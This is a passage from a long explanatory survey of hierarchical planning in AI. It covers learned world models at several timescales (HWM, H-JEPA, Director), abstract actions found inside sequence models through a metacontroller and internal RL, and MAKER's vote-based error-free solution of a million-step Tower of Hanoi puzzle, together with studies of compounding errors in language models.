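Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez cite Richard Sutton's argument for minimising human design so that people don't build mistaken assumptions into a system. They grant that robots trained with less built-in structure are substantially better at walking and dexterous handling of objects. But they doubt that the same approach can produce a general household robot, because it would need too much experience and computation. This objection would be weaker if programs could find a good structure with little of either. They propose that engineers choose the main modules and that robots continue to learn new controllers and ways of recognising things after delivery.

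## World models that plan at two timescales

Konidaris's cupboard robot learned symbols for skills that people had programmed. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, wants machines to learn these larger actions too. His approach starts with a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of actions. A system can use it to compare possible actions before taking any of them.

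### LeCun's proposal

In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed building world models from a component called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor then estimates the representation of the next observation, not its individual pixels. Because the two learn together, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss a similar case from physics, the law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature, which works even though it ignores the position and speed of every molecule.

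The proposed hierarchical version, H-JEPA, would stack such models to cover different timescales, as VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* explains. The lower model predicts the near future in detail, while the upper model predicts further ahead in less detail. To plan, the upper level looks for a few abstract actions that lead to the goal, and the states it predicts along the way become targets for the level below. On a trip to the airport, the upper level might predict only that the traveller will be at the station in ten minutes, and the lower level would look for movements that get the traveller there by then.

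This was a design, not a working system. Two years later, in slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) still listed hierarchical planning among the things AI was missing. In the 2026 conversation, LeCun, who doubts that language models alone can plan this way, again said that researchers would need hierarchical models. He added that deciding which level to use for each problem is "a different story".

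### Training the upper model

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presents HWM, a working system with two timescales. HWM adds an upper model to an existing one-level world model. In the robot-arm experiments, the existing model was Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts the result of one small movement. Seven numbers specify each movement by giving the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

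The upper model learns from about 130 hours of recordings of robot arms, without any reward:

1. The program takes a segment of up to four seconds and picks three moments: the beginning, the end and a random one in between.
2. The encoder turns the images from these moments into representations z₁, z₂ and z₃.
3. An action encoder compresses all the movements between one moment and the next into an abstract action of four numbers. This gives l₁ and l₂.
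4. The upper model predicts z₂ from z₁ and l₁, and then z₃ from what came before and l₂.
5. The program adjusts the upper model and the action encoder to make the predictions more accurate.

Nobody names these abstract actions or specifies their purpose. The action encoder outputs only four numbers, so it has to keep the information that most helps predict where a movement ends. But each abstract action covers the movement between two arbitrary moments and may begin halfway through a grasp, so it is much less like "go to the airport" than a hand-written task is.

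Predicting in large jumps also reduces errors when looking further ahead. To look two seconds ahead, the lower model may need 16 predictions in a row, each based on the last, so errors accumulate, while the upper model needs only one. In tests on recordings, the lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds.

### Why a one-level planner leaves the cup behind

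In the main test, the robot receives an image of the desired final scene, together with the final position of its gripper, and has to move a cup there. A one-level planner searches for movements whose predicted result is as close as possible to the goal:

minimise | z_goal − F₁(z_now, a₁, …, a₆) |

F₁ is the lower model, a₁ to a₆ are the next six movements, and the bars stand for the total difference between two representations. But the gripper must first move away from its final position to fetch the cup.

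A simplified example with distances shows what goes wrong. Suppose that the gripper is 30 cm to the left of the target and the cup is another 20 cm further left. Measure the mismatch with the goal as the gripper's distance from the target plus the cup's distance from the target. At the start it is 30 + 50 = 80. If the planner can look only 20 cm of movement ahead, it compares two results:

- Move towards the target: 10 + 50 = 60
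- Move to the cup: 50 + 50 = 100

The robot chooses the target and arrives there with an empty gripper and a mismatch of 50. Every movement from there increases the mismatch, so the robot is stuck.

HWM's upper planner looks for two abstract actions, and it judges them only by where the second one ends:

minimise | z_goal − F₂(z_now, l₁, l₂) |

In the example, fetching the cup and then carrying it to the target ends with a mismatch of 0, so the temporary rise to 100 does not matter. The subgoal is the state that the upper model F₂ predicts after the first abstract action. The lower planner minimises the difference from this subgoal instead of the goal, so moving left towards the cup now reduces the difference. The robot makes one movement, takes a new image and plans again at both levels.

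A one-level planner could in principle plan far enough ahead to cover the whole task, but a plan of 16 movements contains 112 numbers to search over, and its predictions would be less reliable. The upper planner searches over two abstract actions, which contain eight numbers in total. It tries 3,000 combinations, keeps the best 22, samples new ones around them and repeats this for 15 rounds.

HWM does not guarantee that the lower planner can reach the subgoal, so it faces the same problem as a task planner without the downward refinement property. To reduce the risk, the upper planner tries only abstract actions within the range that occurred in training. Abstract actions made up of four numbers worked best on the arm. With too few numbers, the upper planner found no valid plans, and with too many, it proposed subgoals that were harder for the lower planner to reach.

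### What the second level added

The researchers compared one-level and two-level planning on the arm and on two simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place and navigating mazes the system had not seen. For each task, they added the upper level to a different existing world model.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Move a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Move a box | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 29% | 71% |
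| Push a block, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push a block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, goal 5–8 cells away | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, goal 13–16 cells away | 44% | 83% |

The 50 cup trials were five repetitions of ten set-ups, and most set-ups either always worked or always failed, so the 70% is closer to seven successes in ten than to 35 in 50. The one-level planner's 44% in the hardest mazes is also uncertain. A one-level planner scored 63% there in a separate comparison of model sizes, so the two-level system's advantage may be 20 percentage points instead of 39. In both simulated tasks, larger one-level models did no better than smaller ones, so the two-level system's extra size doesn't explain its lead.

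HWM also did better than HIQL, a reinforcement learning method in which one policy chooses subgoals and another reaches them. HIQL scored 20% on the longest block task and 48% in the hardest mazes. On the arm, the closest competitor was π0.5-DROID, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It scored 68% with the cup and 36% with the box, though it was given a different kind of goal, used an extra camera and was trained on far more data.

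The second level also saved computation. On the block task, two-level planning succeeded more often while using a third of the computation per planning step. For the mazes, the reported saving is fourfold in the discussion of the results but at most threefold in the summary.

In the most informative test, researchers prepared one subgoal for the one-level planner in each set-up, an image of the gripper at the point where it should grasp the object. The planner then succeeded in 80% of trials with both the cup and the box. It could already carry out each half of the task and lacked only the division into halves. HWM, using its own subgoals, succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box, so its subgoals were almost as useful as the human-made ones. Its failures came mostly from misjudged depth and near misses, probably because the predicted subgoals lose fine detail.

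### A separate description for each level

HWM's two levels share one representation, so the upper level predicts further ahead but in the same detail. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a successor that LeCun also co-wrote, comes closer to the 2022 proposal. Each level has its own encoder, which computes a new representation from the one below. The team trained up to four levels together, with steps at each level lasting twice as long as those at the level below.

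In one task, a four-legged simulated robot has to walk through a maze. Its legs swing back and forth many times while its location changes slowly. The team trained small networks to recover facts about the robot from each level's representation. These networks could recover the robot's location at every level, but they recovered less about its legs at higher levels. The program dropped the leg information because leg positions are hard to predict far ahead, even though no one had specified that legs were irrelevant to finding a route.

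Across 50 pairs of starting points and goals in this maze, one-level planning succeeded 18% of the time and three-level planning 73%. Part of the gain comes from a better measure of distance. In the lowest representation, almost all distant places look equally far from the goal, while in the higher ones the distance shrinks steadily along the corridors. But a one-level planner given only the top level's measure of distance succeeded just 22% of the time. An HWM-style planner with three timescales and a single representation succeeded little more than half as often as the full system. In this maze, longer steps and coarser representations were thus much more useful together than separately, which agrees with Konidaris's results in the taxi problem.

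The coarser descriptions did not appear in every task. In the block task and a task of picking up a cube, everything changes at a similar speed, and the higher levels discarded little detail. Videos of real robots caused a worse problem. The room, lighting and objects differed between videos but stayed the same within each one, so the encoder kept this easily predicted background and discarded the robot's arm, which made the model's plans worthless. The team fixed this by adding a training objective that requires the model to infer the action taken between two successive representations.

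This failure exposes a weakness in the principle behind the proposal. A good state abstraction leaves out details that don't matter for the decision, and these aren't always the details that a JEPA leaves out because it can't predict them. In the maze they are the same, but in the videos people had to add a rule that made the arm matter. With that rule, a second level improved the plans for the real robot. The team judged these plans only by how closely they followed a human operator's path in 16 recorded clips, and no robot carried them out.

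### Director's manager and worker

A system called Director had combined a world model with learned subgoals four years earlier, but it learned from reward. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes its two policies, a manager and a worker. Every eight steps, the manager picks a subgoal in the world model's representation, and the worker chooses the primitive actions.

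A representation in Director has 1,024 numbers, too many for the manager to choose freely. Another network therefore compresses it into eight choices with eight possibilities each, which still allows 8^8, or about 17 million, different subgoals. The worker earns a reward for resembling the subgoal:

r = (g · s) / m²

Here g is the subgoal, s is the state the worker has reached, g · s is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and m is the length of the longer vector. The reward is 1 if g and s are identical, and 0.5 if s points in the same direction as g but is half as long. The manager, not the worker, receives the reward for the task itself, plus a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

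Hafner and colleagues tested Director on tasks where reward is rare. In four mazes, a four-legged robot with a forward-facing camera earned reward only while touching the goal. Dreamer, a flat learner, solved the smallest maze, and Plan2Explore, a flat learner with an exploration bonus, made some progress on it, but neither learned to solve the larger ones. Director learned to reach the goal in all four. In another task, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order and earned reward only after completing the sequence. Plan2Explore earned some reward with four pads and none with six, while Director found every sequence. Hafner and colleagues report learning curves over five runs rather than success rates.

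Much of Director's advantage probably comes from how it explores. It succeeded in the mazes only when the manager received an exploration bonus, and giving the worker one too made the legs move too chaotically. On ordinary games and control tasks, it matched Dreamer only when the worker also received the task's reward. The manager and worker can also divide the work very unevenly. In the video game Pong, the manager set a goal image with a higher score, and the worker had to learn how to win.

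### What people still decided

In all three systems, the program learned what the abstract actions achieve and worked out the primitive actions, and nobody had to name anything. People decided the following:

| | Director | HWM | H-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of levels | Two | Two | Up to four |
| Length of an upper step | Eight primitive steps | Random on the arm and block tasks, 10 steps in the mazes | Twice the step below, or three times for real-robot video |
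| Training data | The agent's own attempts | Recordings | Recordings |
| Goal | A reward | An image | An image |
| How far it plans | 16 steps, plus an estimate of later reward | About 4 seconds on the arm, up to 470 steps in the mazes | About 100 steps in the walking maze, 7 seconds for real-robot video |

These choices affect the results. In the hardest mazes, HWM succeeded 50% of the time when each upper step lasted six primitive steps and 78% when it lasted 12. H-JEPA did best with three levels in the walking maze, where adding a fourth reduced success to 63%. On the block task it did best with two, probably because the recordings were too short to train a third. Zhang and colleagues suggest varying the length of the steps with the situation. That would bring the method closer to finding natural breaks in a task, such as the moment when the gripper closes on the cup.

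The recordings may also contain some of the human knowledge that the designers left out. People steered the robot arms in much of the data, so many segments show an arm reaching for an object and then carrying it. But HWM's upper level also helped in the maze, where the data came from random movements.

These plans are still short. Director's robot had up to a minute to reach the goal, but the manager trained on imagined sequences of only two subgoals, which covered about a third of a second of movement. Even HWM's 470 steps are far fewer than the tens of millions of motor commands Russell estimated for a drive to work. If each new level doubled the length of a step, as in H-JEPA's simulated tasks, extending a plan from 100 steps to ten million would take about 17 more levels.

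## Long actions found inside a trained sequence model

HWM cut its recordings into abstract actions at arbitrary moments. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi and colleagues at Google (2025) looked for better places to cut by examining the inside of small sequence models that had already learned to imitate skilled behaviour. These models work like language models but predict an agent's next move instead of the next token.

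### A test task in an unfamiliar order

Their first environment is a 7 × 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, numbered 0 to 7. The agent moves one cell at a time and has to step on certain colours in a certain order. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt. The tasks consist of four subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit in turn:

A = 0-1, B = 2-3, C = 4-5, D = 6-7

Each of the 16 training tasks combines three subgoals. For example, A-C-B means visiting 0-1-4-5-2-3. The test task, A-B-C-D-A-B, is twice as long, and none of its transitions between subgoals (A-B, B-C, C-D and D-A) appears in the training tasks. A model that only repeats familiar sequences will therefore go wrong after the first subgoal.

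The second environment has a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", on a 4 × 4 grid with four colours and one wall. At each of up to 500 time steps, the agent sets the force at eight joints. Training tasks involve three colours, while the test task involves four and again uses only transitions that never occur in training.

The sequence model learned from recordings of experts carrying out the training tasks. It learned to predict the expert's next action and, as a side task, the next observation. The recordings did not include the subgoals.

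### Reading the subgoal and changing it

Inside such a model, each layer adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which was 256 numbers long in these models. Let e be this list at one layer and one moment. The researchers first used a probe, a simple classifier that tries to work out the expert's current subgoal from e:

p(g) = softmax(W e) for subgoal g

W is a table of weights that the probe learns while the sequence model stays unchanged, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. In the grid, accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% from the middle layers onward. No probe could be right every time, because an expert's first steps towards a red cell may also be the first steps towards a green one. A probe can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

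The team therefore intervened in the residual stream with a controller, a matrix U that changes the activations as follows:

e → e + U e

The change depends on e, so the same controller can push the model left in one situation and right in another, as long as both moves serve the same subgoal. The researchers trained one controller per subgoal in the middle of the model, using labels for the subgoal the expert was pursuing. In the grid, they limited each controller to a rank-16 matrix, which takes 8,192 numbers to specify instead of 65,536. By switching controllers in a new order, they could get the model to complete sequences longer than any in its training data. The model already had what it needed to pursue each subgoal, but people still had to supply the labels.

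### A second network that learns when to switch

To do without the labels, Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network, the metacontroller, and froze the original model, so that its weights could no longer change. For each recording, the metacontroller works as follows:

1. It processes the residual stream for the whole sequence, including what happens later.
2. At every step it proposes a code z̃ of eight numbers, drawn at random from a normal distribution whose mean and spread it has calculated.
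3. A switching unit, which receives only past and present information, produces a number β between 0 and 1.
4. The metacontroller combines the proposal with the previous code: z_t = β × z̃ + (1 − β) × z_{t−1}.
5. A decoder turns z_t into a controller U, which changes the residual stream as before.

If one number in the old code is 0.2 and its proposed replacement is 0.8, a β of 0.01 gives 0.206, so the old controller continues almost unchanged. A β of 0.99 gives 0.794, and a new controller takes over.

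The metacontroller needs the rest of the sequence during training because an expert's subgoal often becomes clear only later. But with access to the future, it could simply pass on the expert's next moves in code. The training objective discourages this:

loss = Σ_t [ −log p(a_t | o_1…o_t, z_1…z_t) + α × KL_t ]

The first term is small when the controlled model assigns high probability to the expert's action a_t, given the observations o and the codes z so far. KL_t measures how far the distribution of proposed codes is from a standard normal distribution, which contains no information about the recording. The factor α sets the size of the penalty for passing on this information. Information that helps predict many later actions, such as the current subgoal, lowers the first term most for the same penalty.

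After training, β was almost always close to 0 or 1, and it jumped to 1 when the expert changed subgoal. The objective had no explicit penalty for frequent switching, whereas the option-critic needed an added margin to keep its options from becoming shorter.

The codes also worked outside the recordings they came from, but not reliably. The researchers collected codes that had led the ant to a particular colour and activated them in new layouts at step 30, when the ant might already be heading elsewhere. The ant then reached the chosen colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the intervention. For the transition from colour 0 to colour 1, which never occurs in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes came from random samples, so better ones may exist.

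### What happens if the base model keeps learning

To test whether the base model has to stay frozen, the researchers also trained both networks together. In the grid they started both from scratch, and for the ant they started from the pretrained base model but let it keep changing. For most values of α, the combined system switched only at the beginning, so a single code covered the whole episode, much as one option can take over in the option-critic. This is probably because a base model that can still change learns to turn one code into an entire route, which makes a second code unnecessary.

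The team then varied α and compared how much information the codes carried with how well the system predicted actions. With a frozen model, a slight increase in information at one point made the predictions much better, and the switches there matched the subgoals. Because the improvement was so sharp, many values of α led to this solution. When the networks learned together, the sharp improvement disappeared.

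Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that freezing the pretrained model is essential. The ant experiment supports this better than the grid experiment, where the unfrozen version was trained from scratch and so also lacked pretraining. But the researchers drew these curves from one pretrained model per environment and checked by hand whether the switches matched the subgoals. A different objective, such as one that penalises a code for staying active too long, might also allow the two networks to learn together.

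### Reinforcement learning over controllers

In the test tasks, the agent earns 1 point for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise. The researchers first tried ordinary fine-tuning, using a variant of GRPO, a common method for training language models by reinforcement. It compares the reward R of each attempt with the others in the same batch:

A = (R − average R) / spread of R

The method makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are 0, so A is 0 and the model learns nothing. The pretrained model completed the test task about once in a million attempts, so it would rarely have a success to learn from.

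The team's alternative, called internal RL, treats the sequence model as part of the environment. A new policy, which has no access to the future, replaces the part of the metacontroller that proposed codes. This policy chooses a code, which the decoder turns into a controller. The frozen model then produces primitive actions under that controller until the switching unit triggers the choice of a new code. Only the new policy learns from the reward.

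This shortens the search because the agent varies whole subgoals instead of single moves. If every code reliably carried out one of the four subgoals in the grid, the test task would require six choices. There would be 4^6 = 4,096 possible sequences, and a random explorer would find the right one about once in 4,000 attempts. This estimate is idealised because the real policy chooses eight continuous numbers and its codes sometimes fail.

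Credit assignment gets easier too. For one attempt, the two methods change their policies in proportion to

- ordinary fine-tuning: A × Σ ∇ log π(a_t | history), over all T primitive actions
- internal RL: A × Σ ∇ log π(z_m | history), over the M chosen codes

The term ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes a choice more likely. After a successful attempt of 100 moves, ordinary fine-tuning reinforces all 100, including any irrelevant or slightly harmful ones, and the random variation adds up. Internal RL would reinforce only about six choices. Internal RL therefore has the greatest advantage when the codes are simple and each lasts a long time.

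The researchers compared five methods in both environments:

| Method | How long an action lasts | Result within a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | One step | Did not learn the task |
| CompILE, an earlier method that divides recordings into segments | One learned segment | Success stayed close to zero |
| Internal RL with a new code at every step | One step | More early successes, but did not learn from them |
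| Internal RL after training both networks together | Often the whole episode | Success stayed close to zero |
| Internal RL with a frozen base model | Until the switching unit calls for a new code | High success rate |

The third method is the most informative because it explored with codes and still failed. Trying out new behaviour was therefore not enough, and the agent also had to assign credit to actions of the right length. The results are medians over 30 runs, with ten pretrained models per environment. For the ant, a score of 100% means doing as well as the expert, which completed only 70% of the test tasks.

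The comparison with CompILE is less certain because CompILE normally works from raw observations, and Kobayashi and colleagues adapted it to their own architecture "as best as possible". They also chose each method's settings, including α, by how well the method later learned the test task. The reward therefore had some influence on which set of abstract actions the agent ended up with, although the metacontroller never received the reward in training.

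### Recovering a level and inventing one

The metacontroller recovered a level of abstraction without labels for the subgoals or for when they changed, but that level was already present in its data. The designers had built every task from those subgoals, and the experts followed the tasks. For the ant, the designers even gave the expert the direction of the shortest path from each cell and rewarded it for moving that way.

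Colours 0 and 1 form a unit only because the designers always put them next to each other. If the designers had paired 0 with 5, the metacontroller would presumably have learned that pair instead. A doorway, by contrast, connects two rooms whether or not anyone uses it as a subgoal, so a program like that of Machado and colleagues can find it without an expert. The successful policy in the test task was new only in how it arranged existing subgoals.

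A program would invent a level if it found useful abstract actions that neither its designers nor its training data contained. One test would be to train the sequence model on agents that learned each task as a whole, with no subgoals in the task or the reward. To pass, the program would have to find long actions that make unrelated new tasks easier. Another test would be to add a second metacontroller that groups the first one's codes into still larger actions, in combinations that never recur in the recordings. In both tests, the new actions should work better than arbitrary segments of the same length, because any program can divide a recording in a new way.

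Recovering abstract actions from the experts' recordings is still valuable. CompILE and the jointly trained networks had the same recordings, but neither produced abstract actions that helped in the test task. People also learn most of their abstract actions, such as "go to the airport", from others. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent should be able to infer other agents' goals from their behaviour and reuse what it learns.

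Something similar may happen when developers train language models to reason. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) argues that worked examples supply the raw material for reasoning skills but leave the skills entangled, and that reinforcement learning then separates them. In its experiments, models trained by reinforcement on compound examples did as well on the individual skills as models taught those skills directly, and could also combine them in new ways. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the separate skills can be identified from the examples alone. Here too, training recovers skills that must already be in the examples.

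### Attempts with large language models

Kobayashi and colleagues leave large language models to future work, though they consider reasoning a promising application. By early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the metacontroller on such a model, and it is uncertain how much it would find there. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that models completing rhyming couplets often settled on a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom planned far ahead. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. Data quality could be another obstacle, because ordinary text is much less orderly than the recordings used in the Google experiments. In those experiments, the sequence model could still learn from clumsy experts, but the metacontroller separated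 the subgoals better the closer the recordings came to optimal behaviour.

The method most similar to internal RL is *CodeSkill* (2026), which is designed for language-model agents that write software. It divides recordings of expert work into segments of varying length and learns a numerical code for each skill, at several levels. The codes then influence the language model's output, and reinforcement learning refines them. Like internal RL, *CodeSkill* combines learned segments with reinforcement learning, but it too starts from expert behaviour.

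Other work shares only part of the method. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a policy to choose changes to a language model's residual stream, but the policy makes a new choice for every token. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) replaces the large vocabulary with a small set of learned codes and also makes one choice per token. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes two similar systems, BWArea and CoLA, and notes that researchers have tested this approach only on models of moderate size. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* uses options that last for many tokens, but to reduce how often a model loads different parts of its network into memory, not to plan.

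*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds directions in a language model's activations that correspond to behaviours such as reflection, without using human labels, and strengthens or weakens those behaviours by changing the activations. The method analyses activations one moment at a time, whereas a metacontroller keeps a code active over many steps and learns when to replace it. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) explains that timing matters because a change that helps a model explore ideas may hinder it when it has to check them strictly.

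Skipping the training stage has not worked well so far. *SkillMem* (2026) stores learned skills for groups of cooperating language models. One of its experiments took skills directly from Qwen3-8B's activations, without further training. In one version, the model generated the skill codes itself and never did better than with no skills. In another, the researchers extracted directions from the activations, which did no harm on some benchmarks but badly reduced performance on others. The network that read these codes had been trained on a different kind of code, so the results don't rule out useful long actions inside the model.

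Developers can also have a language model write its subgoals as text. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent writes a subgoal, keeps it for several tool calls and replaces it once it has achieved it or no longer needs it. Reinforcement learning trains both the choice of subgoals and the actions that carry them out. People can read these subgoals directly, but to learn what an eight-number code means, they have to activate it and watch where the ant goes.

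## A million-step puzzle solved with a decomposition supplied in advance

A system can have a complete and correct plan and still fail, because it makes a mistake in carrying the plan out. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. At 99% accuracy, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time:

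0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The same formula gives the number of steps H that a system can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy the figure is 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is about 6,900. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy gains that look tiny on short tests can therefore greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. But an even chance of completing 1,048,575 steps requires an error rate of about 7 in 10 million.

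The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. With n discs it takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length.

### Voting on every move

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used a language model to solve the 20-disc puzzle. MAKER handles each move separately. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. It must return the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next call.

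The team used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, so with one answer per move it would almost certainly have failed within the first several thousand moves. MAKER therefore takes a vote:

1. It asks the model for several answers to the same move.
2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
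3. It counts identical answers and accepts the first one that is k votes ahead of every other.

If the correct answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the correct answer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of exactly one in a thousand, the formula gives these results for the whole puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | How often the wrong move wins | Chance of a perfect solution |
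|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson's team required a lead of three votes (k = 3) for each move, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct. Each move took at least three model calls, so the full solution took more than 3.1 million. The team had chosen the model by measuring error rates on a random sample of moves and projecting the cost of the full puzzle. It estimated that the other proprietary models would have cost thousands of dollars more.

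The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. This holds only if each call covers a single step. When a call covers many steps, two answers count as the same vote only if every step matches, and correct answers become rare. With 10,000 steps per call and the same error rate, the cost is more than ten thousand times higher according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

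Voting also works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, one move took 18 votes. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, and in several answers the model mistook the bottom disc of one peg for the top one. The correct answer eventually won, but if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, extra votes make the wrong result more likely. Discarding suspect answers helped mainly by reducing these repeated errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become circular.

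### What the researchers supplied

The strategy in every prompt consisted of two rules:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disc, move the smallest disc one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disc.

Repeating these rules solves the puzzle for any even number of discs. The model only had to check which disc had moved last, apply the matching rule and write down the new position, without ever looking more than one move ahead.

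People also chose the division into single moves, the notation for positions and the information that each call received. MAKER has no abstract actions. The puzzle has natural levels, which earlier programs found by considering the largest disc first, but the two rules make them unnecessary. As in the factory plans, the number of steps is a poor measure of how hard the plan was to find.

Meyerson and colleagues write that they wanted to test execution separately from insight, that their method takes the definition of a step as given, and that discovering the best decomposition automatically is an open question. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes MAKER in its announcement *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as focused on "flawless execution of a known plan". Language models can also supply this particular plan, since the two rules are the strategy they suggest most often when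 the prompt doesn't include one. But the puzzle is famous, so the solution probably appears many times in their training data.

In a smaller experiment, the team also let the model choose the decomposition. In some calls, the model split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and specified how to combine the results. In others, it voted on the proposed splits. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards automatic decomposition, although ways of splitting up a multiplication have long been standard school material.

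### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

MAKER was partly a response to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models had to list the whole solution in one response. Claude almost always solved the puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves. The models began to fail at around eight discs, or 255 moves, and with more discs their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, even though they were mostly well below their output limits.

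The Apple team concluded that such models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise to harder planning tasks. Critics objected to its tests. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens. It argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in this puzzle requires almost no search. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the Apple study's problems in another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution.

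The study's limit of 64,000 tokens is too low for the largest puzzles. A solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, which leaves about two tokens per move, too few to name a disc and two pegs. But a full solution for eight or ten discs fits within the limit, so answer length doesn't explain those failures. With ten discs, Claude typically made its first mistake after about 100 moves. The program-writing test isn't good evidence of planning, because it was preliminary and a model may have memorised the program.

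In the Apple study, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The models no longer had to find a plan, so at least in this condition they failed at following one. MAKER's results support that reading, because GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, had a roughly constant error rate as the number of discs increased when it had to make only one move at a time.

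A constant error rate does not explain everything, because a longer task can apparently make each step less reliable. With a constant rate, the first mistake would come at roughly the same move in every large puzzle, but Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs and after move 100 with ten.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that involves no planning. They gave each model the knowledge it needed in a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. The prompts also supplied the plan by naming one word at each turn, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

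In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted longer, even though the task required the same knowledge from all of them.

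Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The cause might have been the growing length of the conversation or the model's own mistakes in it. To find out, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

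When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy dropped as the share of errors in those earlier answers rose. Sinha's team calls this self-conditioning and suggests that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, because another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers. Making the models larger reduced the harm from long conversations but not from earlier errors.

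Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks rather than just continue a text, or because the conversation no longer contained their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each turn afresh. For models that did not reason, removing the earlier turns from the prompt also helped. MAKER does this by design, giving each call only the current position and the previous move.

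The team also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six. These were leading models in 2025, so the numbers are an outdated measure of what is possible. Majority voting helped only slightly here, probably because the vote came after many steps instead of after each one.

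Adding up numbers is a much narrower task than most real work, where there may be several correct plans and time to correct a mistake. In the Sinha experiments, any mistake is final when measuring how long a task a model can complete. But the team also reports self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website.

### Do agents have a half-life?

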